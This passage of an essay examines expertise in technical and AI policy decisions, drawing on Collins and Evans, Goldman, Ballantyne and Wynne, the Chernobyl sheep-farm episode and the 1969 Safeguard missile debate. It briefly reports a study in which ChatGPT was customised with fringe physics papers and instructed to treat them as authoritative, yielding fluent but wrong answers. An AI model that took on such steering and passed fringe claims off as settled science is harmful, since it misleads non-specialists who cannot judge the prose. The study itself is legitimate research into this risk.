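| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Specialists placed Collins close to the physicists and well above everyone else. The samples are tiny, and Collins ran the study, but a gap of six points or more between him and the astronomers is hard to attribute to chance.

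Passing is limited evidence of expertise. The organisers of the first game banned mathematical questions, because Collins couldn't do the calculations, and edited out signs of personal style. Most of the other games compare groups, so they show little about whether a particular person has the expertise. Passing also doesn't give someone the right to decide. After the argument over noise, Collins accepted that the judgement about the detectors belonged to Barish, who had to act on it and take responsibility for it.

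Interactional expertise also goes out of date. When Collins and the physicists were asked why a future detector should be underground, he thought the physicists had got it wrong. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, but the field had since decided that a different source of disturbance mattered more. Someone who learned to talk about AI and biology in 2025 would have fallen behind much faster, because later models no longer make some of the laboratory mistakes that models made that year.

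Collins found knowledge of people the hardest to recover. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because the specialists no longer took Weber seriously. To an outsider the paper looks worthy of a Nobel prize. Knowing which papers a field ignores is part of its expertise, and outsiders can't learn this by reading alone. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, urged members of the second chamber of parliament to look up the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug used against HIV. The literature existed, but they could not tell from reading it that most specialists had rejected it.

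### Scientists as ordinary citizens

The astronomers' score in Collins's game bears on a provocative claim in Collins and Evans's 2002 paper, that scientists, "as scientists, have nothing special to offer" to technical decisions outside their own specialism. They argue that scientists should have the same standing there as any other citizen. Scientists learn about distant fields from colleagues, journalists and journals, all of which simplify, so they often end up more certain than the specialists are.

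The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and one had sat on committees reviewing the field. Yet specialists gave them an average of 2.4 per question, where 2 meant "unconvincing", compared with 2.1 for the social scientists. That supports the claim for specific knowledge of detectors. The game did not test more general skills, such as spotting a badly designed experiment, at which a scientist from another field may well do better than most citizens. Collins and Evans also allow for *referred expertise*, where a manager who has done one kind of science can use that experience to run a project in another.

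A famous AI researcher might warn that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The researcher says that AI will let one country find and destroy another's missiles, and that the second country, fearing this, will strike first. The first claim depends partly on what AI can extract from satellite images and sonar recordings, which the researcher can help to judge, although people who hunt submarines should be consulted too. The second claim is about how governments behave when they fear losing their weapons. They might strike, but they could also hide the missiles better, build more or negotiate. Even with a prize for work on neural networks, the researcher knows no more about this than any well-read citizen.

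Collins and Evans treat gravitational-wave physics as a field that will eventually settle its disputes, but they put global warming among the *reflexive historical sciences*, which study a unique course of events that people's own decisions will alter. Deterrence belongs there too, because nobody can rerun the Cold War and a forecast of war may prompt leaders to avoid it. Specialists in such fields may never agree, and their predictions get few fair tests. This is a reason to trust strategists less than physicists, though it doesn't make the AI researcher any more trustworthy. As Collins and Evans point out, it does leave a larger part of the decision to politics.

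### The technical and political phases

Collins and Evans separate finding out what is true from deciding what to do. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, call these the *technical phase* and the *political phase*, though they are two aspects of a decision and need not happen in that order. Only people with relevant expertise have standing in the technical phase, and they have to take part in person because the discussion keeps raising points that nobody foresaw. In the political phase, standing comes from having a stake in the outcome, and people can express their preferences through a vote or a survey, or send a lawyer to speak for them. An engineer who sells her shares in an AI company transfers that stake to the buyer but keeps her expertise.

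In a democracy, the political phase takes priority. A minister may allow a model's release even if every evaluator has warned against it. But Collins and colleagues insist that the minister not misrepresent the advice, for instance by saying the evaluators were divided when they were not.

Collins and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of presenting a moral aim as a technical finding. In the 1990s, campaigners stopped a company from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil platform, at sea. Everyone in the technical dispute later agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage than disposing of it on land. Some people may still believe that nobody should use the sea as a dump, whatever the effect on fish. Collins and colleagues regard this as a legitimate political aim, provided its holders don't disguise it as a claim about pollution. Similarly, an advocate who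 thinks companies should not build more powerful models shouldn't present that view as a conclusion from biology tests.

Between the two phases, somebody has to decide which fields are relevant. Collins and colleagues leave the choice of question to politicians and the choice of experts to technical specialists. They admit that specialists sometimes choose badly, as when they left out the sheep farmers, and suggest adding social scientists who understand how expertise works. Critics doubt that anyone can separate the phases this cleanly, since the choice of question often determines whose knowledge will count. The theory is more convincing about who should count as an expert within a field than about which fields should be consulted. Collins and Evans conceded in 2002 that they had almost nothing to offer on how to tell relevant fields from irrelevant ones.

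### When two experts disagree

Most lawmakers will never acquire interactional expertise in virology, but they still have to choose between virologists. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers five sources of evidence that a novice could use when two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice cannot judge the question directly.

Many of the statements in a technical argument mean little to a novice, who cannot check them, but the novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman calls this indirect evidence, and warns that a good performance may come from coaching or practice in debate. Collins's game suggests the warning is justified. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave marks of 19 to the real physicists, 17 to the astronomers and 19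 to the other social scientists. Two physicists from unrelated specialisms, who marked the answers later, also did poorly on average, although one of them gave the real specialists clearly higher marks.

Chatbots make fluency an even worse guide. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) customised two versions of ChatGPT by giving each one ten fringe physics papers, with instructions to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the model did not need retraining. Two physicists gave the ordinary ChatGPT 7 and 9 out of ten for its answer on whether gravitational waves exist. They gave the altered version 1 and 0 for answering that the waves exist but are not ripples in spacetime. The team expected the altered version's long, detailed answers to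 convince non-specialists but did not test this. The ordinary version did fairly well, so a lawmaker could reasonably use it to prepare for a hearing, but could not tell from the prose which version was replying.

**Agreement among other experts.** A novice can ask how many other experts take each side. Numbers help only if those experts formed their views with some independence. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 80%. In general, the second endorsement counts for something only if

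P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) > P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Ten AI policy submissions that cite the same preprint come close to this.

Appraisals by other people, such as degrees, prizes and professional reputation, are easy to check, but they apply to particular fields. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone understands viruses but weak evidence that they can get the best performance out of a language model. Reputation can also lag behind specialists' opinion, as it might have for an outsider reading Weber.

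A novice has reason to discount an expert who gains from being believed. An employee of an AI company may lose money if a test delays a release, a campaigner may raise more money if people are frightened, and a virologist may fear rules that would restrict laboratory research. When two experts disagree and both have something to gain, as often happens, their interests don't help the novice choose between them. Bias can also affect a whole field, which makes agreement among its experts even weaker evidence.

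Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be an outsider's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but can look up at the right time and see whether it happens. Outsiders can test predictions about AI in the same way when the outcome will soon be visible, such as how novices will perform in a planned laboratory trial. No one has a record of predicting AI-assisted epidemics, because none has happened. Predicting the laboratory trial well doesn't show that an expert can predict what terrorists will do.

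### Epistemic trespassing

Goldman's novices know that they are novices. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne is more concerned about experts who pass judgement on a field outside their competence without realizing that they are novices there. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Each field has its own evidence and its own skills for interpreting it, and an expert from another field can lack either or both. An engineer who has read all the papers on growing viruses but has never grown one lacks the skills. A virologist who knows how to design a good trial but has not seen the latest model results lacks the evidence.

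Trespassers can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to add, or that their own skills carry over. Ballantyne is sceptical of both defences, because it is difficult to know what a field contains without learning it, and people tend to overestimate how well their skills transfer. But the second defence is sometimes sound. A statistician needs to know very little biology to point out that a laboratory trial had too few participants to detect a modest effect.

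Ballantyne's account becomes awkward for AI policy when applied to *hybridised questions*, which take evidence and skills from two or more fields to answer. "Should this model pass its biological test?" is clearly one. If trespassing means answering a question without the skills of every field involved, then anyone who answers this one alone is a trespasser, including the virologist and the engineer. Accusing someone of trespassing would then be almost useless, since the charge would apply equally to careful and careless people.

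It seems better to ask whether people claim more than their part of the answer supports. A virologist might say, "If the police are right about how many people would try this, then the model adds about this much risk." The virologist is judging the virology and openly borrowing a number from the police. Breaking the question into parts, as Righetti did with the risk of an epidemic, lets each specialist make this kind of judgement.

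Combining the parts also requires knowledge. Multiplying the number of people who would attempt an attack by the chance that an attempt would succeed gives the expected number of successful attacks only if that chance is for the people who would actually try. They might be less skilled than other people with the same degree, or more determined. A virologist doesn't know who they are, and a terrorism researcher may not know which laboratory skills matter.

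Collins and Evans, unlike Ballantyne, explain how two groups of experts can combine what they know. Only one group needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group should take responsibility for the combination. If neither has it, they need a translator with interactional expertise in both fields. So participants in a debate that spans five fields don't each have to learn all five, as long as at least one person can talk competently about both fields wherever two need to be combined.

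### What this would ask of the three groups

Someone arguing that developers must test models for biological risk before release can say that a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic is too high without knowing any virology, because that argument belongs to the political phase. Arguing that the test would detect dangerous models belongs to the technical phase, and for that the advocate needs either interactional expertise or a named specialist to rely on. In their 2015 paper, Collins and Evans suggest checking a claim to interactional expertise by asking whether the person could pass an imitation game, at least in principle, how long they have spent in conversation with the specialists, whether they can tell without being told which papers the specialists take seriously, and whether their idea of expertise ever excludes anyone. Someone who sees every worried person as an expert on viruses would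 fail the last check. The advocate's audience is mostly novices, so Goldman's problem applies to them too. Advocates should therefore tell lawmakers which specialists disagree with them, and whether the ones who agree reached their conclusions independently.

A technologist has contributory expertise in getting a model to perform at its best, and the test would be worth little without it. But technologists usually have no special expertise in whether a beginner could turn the model's answers into a living virus, or in how many beginners would want to. Ballantyne would advise them to find out what biologists and terrorism researchers already know before commenting on either question. A technologist who works for the developer also has a stake in the result. On Goldman's account, they could be most persuasive by publishing predictions before the test, so that people who can't follow the method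 can check them afterwards.

A virologist can say which of the model's answers would really help and whether the test questions cover the difficult steps. But a virologist's opinion of AI can go out of date within months, so they need to keep working with current models, as SecureBio's virologists do. The virologist's view on how much risk society should accept counts no more than any other citizen's. The official who receives the virologist's report and the technologist's results has to decide what the two mean together. That official doesn't need to know how to grow a virus or train a model, but does need to have spent enough time with virologists and technologists to ask the kind of question that Collins asked Barish.

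## Whose knowledge is left out when experts define the problem?

An official who combines a virologist's report with a technologist's results has already accepted someone's decision to consult those two kinds of expert. Collins and Evans say little about how to make that decision. Two of their critics think it shapes everything that follows: Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, and the British sociologist Brian Wynne, whose best-known evidence comes from sheep farms.

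### Sheep, soil and grass

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks, and in July it made the ban indefinite. The last restrictions ended in June 2012.

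Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why the scientists expected so short a ban. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. The ministry had found 1,500 becquerels (a measure of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. If a lamb ate no more caesium, three weeks would be ample:

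1,500 × (1/2)<sup>21/12</sup> ≈ 450

But the lambs did take in more caesium, because the hills have acid, peaty soils, in which it stays available to roots and gets into new grass. The scientists had relied on research on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that new grass grows clean.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) reports long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers, who knew a great deal about hill farming that the scientists did not. Hill farms have very little valley grass, so farmers must sell their lambs in late summer and autumn. Scientists advised them to keep the lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until their caesium levels fell. The radiological reasoning was sound, since *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) found that caesium in upland sheep declined once they came down to enclosed land. But one farmer said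 that so many animals would reduce the valley to "a desert in days", which would also damage the next year's breeding. Some farmers who followed the advice lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would decontaminate the pasture. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep grazing there. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would do poorly behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

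Wynne credits the farmers with knowledge of sheep, grass and markets. Waldman's retelling in *The Physicist and the Shepherd* goes further, saying that they predicted years of contamination. Other scientists were best placed to correct the mistake about soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the caesium would persist and had told the government, but that physicists' thinking dominated official advice. Their knowledge may have been less settled than they remembered, because *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (2016) lists the long-term availability of caesium among the subjects that specialists understood much better after the accident. Still, if the ecologists are right, the ministry's most serious error was to consult the wrong scientists.

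The farmers also doubted scientists' claim that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. Many lived close to the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills amid great secrecy. Scientists said they could rule out Sellafield from the ratio between two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. Farmers asked for hilltop measurements from before 1986, but the ministry sent figures from after the Chernobyl accident, and then some from the coast. Scientists later accepted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This didn't prove that Sellafield was still contaminating the hills, as some farmers believed, but they had been right to distrust the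 official account. Wynne argues that they judged the scientists' claim sensibly, drawing on thirty years' experience of the institutions behind it.

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) point out in *Virtual diversity* that Wynne reports no interviews with the ministry's scientists, so readers learn how the farmers saw the scientists but not what the scientists thought they were doing. Nisbet, a radiation protection specialist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, confirms the soil mistake and calls the government's first response flawed. But Nisbet relies largely on Wynne for what the farmers felt in the early years.

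### Activists who learned the science

Unlike the farmers, AIDS activists in San Francisco got into the scientists' discussions. The sociologist Steven Epstein described their campaign in *Impure Science* (1996), which Collins and colleagues re-examine. The activists objected to double-blind drug trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who gets the new drug and who gets a comparison treatment, often a dummy pill. This design guards against wishful thinking, but a patient with a fatal disease could die while taking the dummy pill.

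Doctors did not recognise the activists' expertise at first. The activists learned enough of the science and of trial methods to propose workable designs of their own, and scientists who had opposed them later congratulated them. The activists also found allies among researchers who already had doubts about how the trials worked. Researchers changed how they designed and ran trials, and some activists took official roles in medical research.

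Epstein thinks political pressure was decisive. Collins and colleagues reply that protest may have won the activists a hearing, but that they would have failed without the technical skill to offer something better. A single campaign that had both pressure and skill can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that people without scientific credentials can learn enough to improve a technical design. Collins and colleagues think such cases are rare, and these activists were well educated and had an unusually strong reason to study. Few sheep farmers would have had the time or desire to do the same.

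The activists also changed the question. Researchers wanted the cleanest possible evidence of whether a drug worked. Patients wanted to know that too, but they also asked how people would stay alive in the meantime. More statistical knowledge alone would not have led a researcher to ask this.

### Who chooses the question

*Seasick on the Third Wave?* (Wynne, 2003) and *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) both replied directly to Collins and Evans. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), Wynne complained that critics still misread his argument about framing as a claim that ordinary people know better than scientists.

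Suppose officials call genetically modified crops a "risk issue". Safety then becomes the only question, and safety specialists become the only relevant experts. Someone who objects because of who will own the seeds, or because regulators seldom admit ignorance, now seems to be disputing the safety science. Officials conclude that the objector doesn't understand it and offer more explanation. Experts cannot correct this mistake by studying safety more closely, because the mistake was to define the issue as only about safety. Wynne accuses Collins and Evans of making it too, by treating nuclear power as a question of whether it is safe and assuming that parliament has already settled everything else.

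Wynne accepts that scientists know more than other people about technical questions in their fields, but thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is.

Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, makes a similar argument about the methods governments use to predict harm, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Regulators have become very good at testing whether individual chemicals are toxic, but people encounter many at once, and regulators have tended to leave out the combinations because they are hard to analyse. Definitions also involve choices that are easy to miss. A rule may protect the "maximally exposed person", and an advisory committee has to decide who that is, which is partly a scientific question and partly one about whom the law should protect. Once officials have adopted such a method, people find it hard to raise objections that do not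 fit its terms. Jasanoff wants governments to ask what any new technology is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know.

Testing whether an AI model can help someone make a virus raises the same difficulty. The question leaves out many people with no technical training, who could take part if lawmakers also asked whether a few companies should decide what such models are for. A lawmaker who asks only about viruses has made a political choice about who takes part, perhaps without noticing.

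The objection is convincing as an account of how agendas get set, but less so if it means that technical and political matters cannot be told apart. Whether caesium stays available to plants in peat does not depend on anybody's values, although somebody had to think of asking about peat. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025), a reply to a newer group of critics, compares science and politics to oil and water in an emulsion, which are hard to separate but remain different substances.

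### Vaccines and lead pipes

Collins and colleagues also propose *virtual diversity*, in which scientists acquire interactional expertise in what affected groups know and take it back to their colleagues, instead of bringing every affected group into science. They reason that Britain has so few hill farmers and so few specialists in radioactive fallout that even a perfectly fair society would almost never produce a specialist who had grown up on a hill farm.

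The proposal has worked in places. In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, researchers who spent a long time with the fishers found that a seasonal fishing ban did not match the local spawning season. Changing the ban helped both the fishers and conservation. In Cumbria, some scientists visited farms repeatedly and stayed for days, and the farmers came to trust the researchers at a nearby institute who were open about what they did not know. But under the proposal, scientists decide which outsiders have something worth learning, and they can get this wrong, as the ministry's scientists did when they thought the farmers had nothing to teach them about fencing sheep.

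The journal *Social Studies of Science* published four critical comments on the proposal in 2025. One, by Shobita Parthasarathy, used the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example. Marc Edwards, an engineer who specialises in lead in water, concluded that river water was drawing lead out of the city's pipes and making people ill. His finding led Flint to return to its previous supply from Detroit. Parthasarathy sees Edwards as exactly the kind of translator that Collins and colleagues want. Yet his focus on lead left other problems unnoticed, including Legionnaires' disease, a dangerous form of pneumonia caught from contaminated water.

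Collins and colleagues answer that Edwards solved one part of the problem, and that a better translator would have dealt with all the residents' complaints. This is fair up to a point, since one incomplete success does not show that the method must fail. But if every failure counts as virtual diversity done badly, no case could count against the idea. Collins and colleagues would need to say beforehand how scientists can tell that they have understood a community well enough. Otherwise, residents who keep attending meetings seem a safer check than a specialist's confidence.

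Collins and colleagues use the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as their own case. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield linking the vaccine to autism, and it took twelve years to retract it. Many parents had seen the first signs of autism in a child shortly after the injection. Epidemiologists, who study disease across whole populations, knew that autism had not detectably risen in countries that adopted the vaccine. Parents could not learn this by watching one child. Unlike the farmers, who had years of relevant practice with sheep, parents gain no special knowledge of what causes autism from having an autistic child. Collins and colleagues say that sociologists led by Jasanoff and Wynne nevertheless sided with the parents. They also blame the revolt against the vaccine for later measles epidemics.

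The case shows the danger of treating every affected group as experts, but it is weaker evidence against Jasanoff and Wynne because it rests partly on their accusers' memories of academic meetings. Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop record Wynne as saying that worried parents were asking "relevant questions" that others had unreasonably dismissed, which is a much weaker claim than that the vaccine causes autism. Under Wynne's own distinction, parents may help decide which questions public health officials should investigate and what choices they should offer, but they have no special authority over the answers. Wynne says less about what officials should do when people keep asking a question after researchers have answered it.

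### Deference to technologists

Some writers on AI policy object to how experts have framed the problem. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a campaign and research group, published a statement by leading AI researchers and others that warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the alarm of the "scientists and experts" who had designed the technology and proposed steps towards global rules. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, argues that Guterres treated a divided community as a united one and passed over the earlier question of whether AI will transform society at all.

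Fisher and Severini argue that people's answers to this question depend largely on their beliefs about history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues more carefully that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. An engineer can say when the current kind of chip will reach its limits, but whether something better will always follow depends on the pattern of invention over centuries, and training neural networks does little to prepare someone to judge that.

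This argument supports only a limited conclusion. Progress since early 2025 has made the prospect of transformative AI much harder to dismiss, and AI researchers were well placed to foresee some of that progress. Fisher and Severini themselves say that near-term policy debates, such as how to evaluate models, rest firmly on technical knowledge. Guterres should still have said which experts were worried and which were not.

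Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist who writes from a classical liberal position, found similar deference in the US government. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he counts 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of a White House advisory committee on AI. The best example is a task force on giving researchers shared access to computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report has detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Whether the price of computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists, and Mittelsteadt says market research shows that it usually does not.

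That last claim is disputable and gets only one sentence, but the complaint about the task force doesn't depend on it. Congress decided who could lead the task force, and the leaders wrote the kind of report engineers write. Mittelsteadt also accepts that most public bodies have too little technical skill, which fits the shortage of AI specialists in government. But an agency that is short of engineers can still defer too much to the few famous ones it hears from.

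These writers would bring in different people. Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop requiring technical backgrounds for leaders, and wants agencies to hire and train other kinds of specialist so that regulation is better targeted. Fisher and Severini want a broader definition of expertise on AI's future. Wynne and Jasanoff want citizens to question the purposes of a technology, and Jasanoff would extend this to companies' product design decisions. Mittelsteadt's reforms could succeed without any citizen having a say. An economist on the task force might have asked whether there was a shortage of computing power, but not whether the public wanted to pay for more AI.

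Distrust of experts' motives also crosses political lines. As Fisher and Severini recount, the investor Marc Andreessen suspects some company chiefs of warning about AI to win rules that shut out competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics from a very different direction, trace optimism about AI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

### What a citizens' panel can decide

Citizens' juries and consensus conferences are meant to give the public a say without requiring it to do science. Organisers recruit a small group of ordinary people, arrange for specialists to brief them and answer their questions, and ask the group for recommendations. The specialists usually supply the facts, and the citizens weigh the values.

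The decision to end the sheep restrictions involved a similar division of work, although the participants were interested parties and not a cross-section of the public. For over twenty years officials had checked whether each animal exceeded the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The Food Standards Agency then asked how much radiation a person who ate a lot of this lamb would receive. Specialists put it at no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a usual reference level of 1. Farmers, unions and meat promoters discussed the findings at a workshop in 2010 and raised other concerns, such as consumers' confidence and the price of sheep, but were not asked to vote on the dose.

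The decisive step, though, came from international radiation specialists, who replaced the limit on meat with an estimate of the dose to people. Until then, most of those involved had preferred to keep the testing. This time the farmers benefited when experts changed the question.

For AI, facts can be separated from values only in some cases. A panel has nothing to add on how many novices completed a laboratory trial, but it can properly judge whether a given risk is acceptable. If it starts from Righetti's 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, however, it also accepts without discussion the choice to study lone attackers rather than state weapons programmes.

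Citizens cannot work out how fast AI will change society by consulting their preferences, and AI researchers have only part of the relevant knowledge. A panel would also need to hear from historians and economists, including about where they disagree.

Jasanoff warns that the public often comes in too late to suggest alternatives, and that people may lack the specialised knowledge or resources to use the opportunities they get. A panel that meets before anyone designs the test could ask for a wider one, or ask whether testing is the right remedy, but after that it can do little more than approve the threshold.

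Lay members of such a panel need something like the interactional expertise in virology that the AIDS activists acquired only if they want to argue that a test is badly designed. Otherwise they need to know what the decision would change for people like them, and how to question the experts who advise them. Wynne's list of how laypeople judge science includes some good questions. Besides checking the experts' track record and interests, as Goldman also advised, laypeople can ask whether the experts admit their mistakes and take account of what other people know. A hill farmer in 1986 could have answered most of these questions without knowing any physics.

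People who ask these questions only of officials can still make serious mistakes. Parents who distrusted government scientists had just as much reason to ask who stood to gain from Wakefield's claim, though it came out only later that Wakefield himself did.

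## What happened when physicists, strategists and software engineers argued over missile defence?

In the summer of 1969, United States senators, who were laypeople, questioned experts about a missile defence system called Safeguard and had to decide whether to pay for it. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming warhead before it lands. President Nixon wanted ABMs to protect Minuteman, a force of about 1,000 nuclear missiles in underground silos. If the Soviet Union destroyed the silos in a surprise attack, the United States would lose part of its power to retaliate.

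Government scientists had been arguing about missile defence for a decade. In January 1967 President Johnson asked every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director whether a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would work. All of them said no, according to the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972). That September the defence secretary nevertheless announced a lighter system, Sentinel, to stop a hypothetical Chinese attack. Citizens protested when the army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston and Chicago. President Nixon then rearranged essentially the same weapons to defend American missile silos and renamed the system Safeguard. By this time nearly every expert had taken a side.

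### How many missiles would survive?

The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, expected that the Soviet Union could build 500 of its large SS-9 missiles by 1975, each with three warheads. He said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist, estimated that about 5% would survive. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had run weapons evaluation for the government, estimated that 25% or more would.

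A simple calculation shows how two competent people could differ so much. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 420 SS-9s with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads, at 1,000 silos. Assume for illustration that 80% of the warheads work, and that one that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo, which was Wohlstetter's figure. Each warhead then has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% chance of success. If the attackers fix the targets beforehand, every silo gets one warhead and 260 silos get a second:

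Survivors = 740 × 0.24 + 260 × 0.24<sup>2</sup> ≈ 193, or 19%

Now suppose the attackers can see which missiles have failed and immediately send others to the same targets, which people at the time called *reprogramming*. About 1,008 warheads work, enough for one to reach every silo, and only 5% of the silos survive.

Accuracy matters just as much. The usual measure is the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, its chance of success once it arrives is

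P = 1 − (1/2)<sup>(R/CEP)²</sup>

For P to be 95%, R must be about 2.1 times the CEP. If the warheads scatter about a third more widely than expected, P falls to roughly 80%. The table shows the share of silos that survive in each case.

| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Targets fixed beforehand | Perfect retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 5% |
| 80% | 30% | 20% |

Modest changes in two assumptions account for the whole difference between Wohlstetter's and Rathjens's results. Doty thought the calculation needed only high school mathematics, and that the two men would have got the same result from the same assumptions. Choosing values for those assumptions was the hard part, because they depended on secret intelligence and on guesses about Soviet engineering six years ahead. *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations* set out the variables and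 methods in public only later, in 1973, and tried to reconstruct what Wohlstetter, Rathjens and Foster had done.

Wohlstetter's defenders denied that his conclusion depended entirely on retargeting. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey pointed out that he had also considered SS-9s carrying one-megaton warheads instead of five-megaton ones, with no retargeting, and had found about the same results. That is plausible, because a missile can carry more of the smaller warheads. If each silo received two warheads with the same 76% chance of success, only about 6% of silos would survive. But a smaller warhead has to land closer to a silo to destroy it, so this attack would require more accurate Soviet guidance systems, though less capable computers.

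Whether the Soviet Union could retarget its missiles was largely a question about computers. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on strategic weapons for more than ten years, explained in the same collection what retargeting might involve. A control system would have to detect each failure, pick a replacement, and either calculate hundreds of flight paths within a few seconds or choose among many stored ones. Some missiles might also need mechanical adjustment. Garwin agreed that retargeting was possible in principle, but said that a Soviet planner would do better to aim two warheads at every silo. Doty added that nobody could rely on such a system without extensive tests with many missiles fired together.

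### The question the numbers left out

Even if the senators had known exactly how many missiles would survive, they could not have decided from that alone whether to buy Safeguard. Doty separates three questions: whether the silos needed protection, whether Safeguard would protect them, and whether its political value, for instance as a bargaining chip in arms talks, justified the price and risk. Supporters concentrated on the first question and opponents on the second, so the two sides often weren't arguing about the same thing.

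Rathjens conceded to the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, but mainly argued that Safeguard would by then do "very, very little" to help. Garwin explained that enough American missiles would survive an attack by a small Soviet force without any defence, while a large force would exhaust Safeguard's interceptors or destroy the two radars on which the defence of the silos depended. Safeguard would be useful only against forces between those sizes. If that range was narrow, the Soviet Union could easily build past it and would be unlikely to stop inside it. Doty estimated that Safeguard would be most effective against about 500 SS-9s, which was the number its supporters predicted.

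Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could enlarge its defence as the threat grew, so it made no sense to test a fixed defence against a growing attack. This would have been a good answer if the Senate had been voting on a research programme, but it was voting on whether to build a particular system, and an enlarged one would have had a different cost. Garwin compared it to selling a climber a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent. Within a year, the Pentagon had moved partway towards the critics' position. In its 1970 statement to Congress, it admitted that the threat might grow considerably larger than Safeguard could handle, and announced work on smaller and cheaper radars.

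Senators also had trouble finding out what the government's own advisers thought. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, describes how officials misrepresented confidential advice in public. Foster told Congress that a committee had endorsed the Safeguard equipment, but one of its members, the physicist Sidney Drell, objected that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. Foster also assured senators that the President's Science Advisory Committee had talked Safeguard over with him before Nixon chose it. According to Garwin, he actually brought it to the committee three days after Nixon's announcement. Only someone who had been present could correct such claims, however much an outsider knew about physics or strategy.

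### The operations researchers' verdict

Operations research is the use of mathematics to study how weapons, factories or transport systems perform. It developed during the Second World War, when analysts worked from battle data. In November 1969 Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), asked the society to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, refused to take part.

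A committee of six spent most of two years on the inquiry. The society's governing council voted eight to five to publish the findings, which appeared in September 1971 with new guidelines for the profession. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), which sided with Safeguard's opponents, reported that two of the eight who voted in favour had helped draft the report. The Federation also reported that one committee member had been a Pentagon official for strategic systems during the debate.

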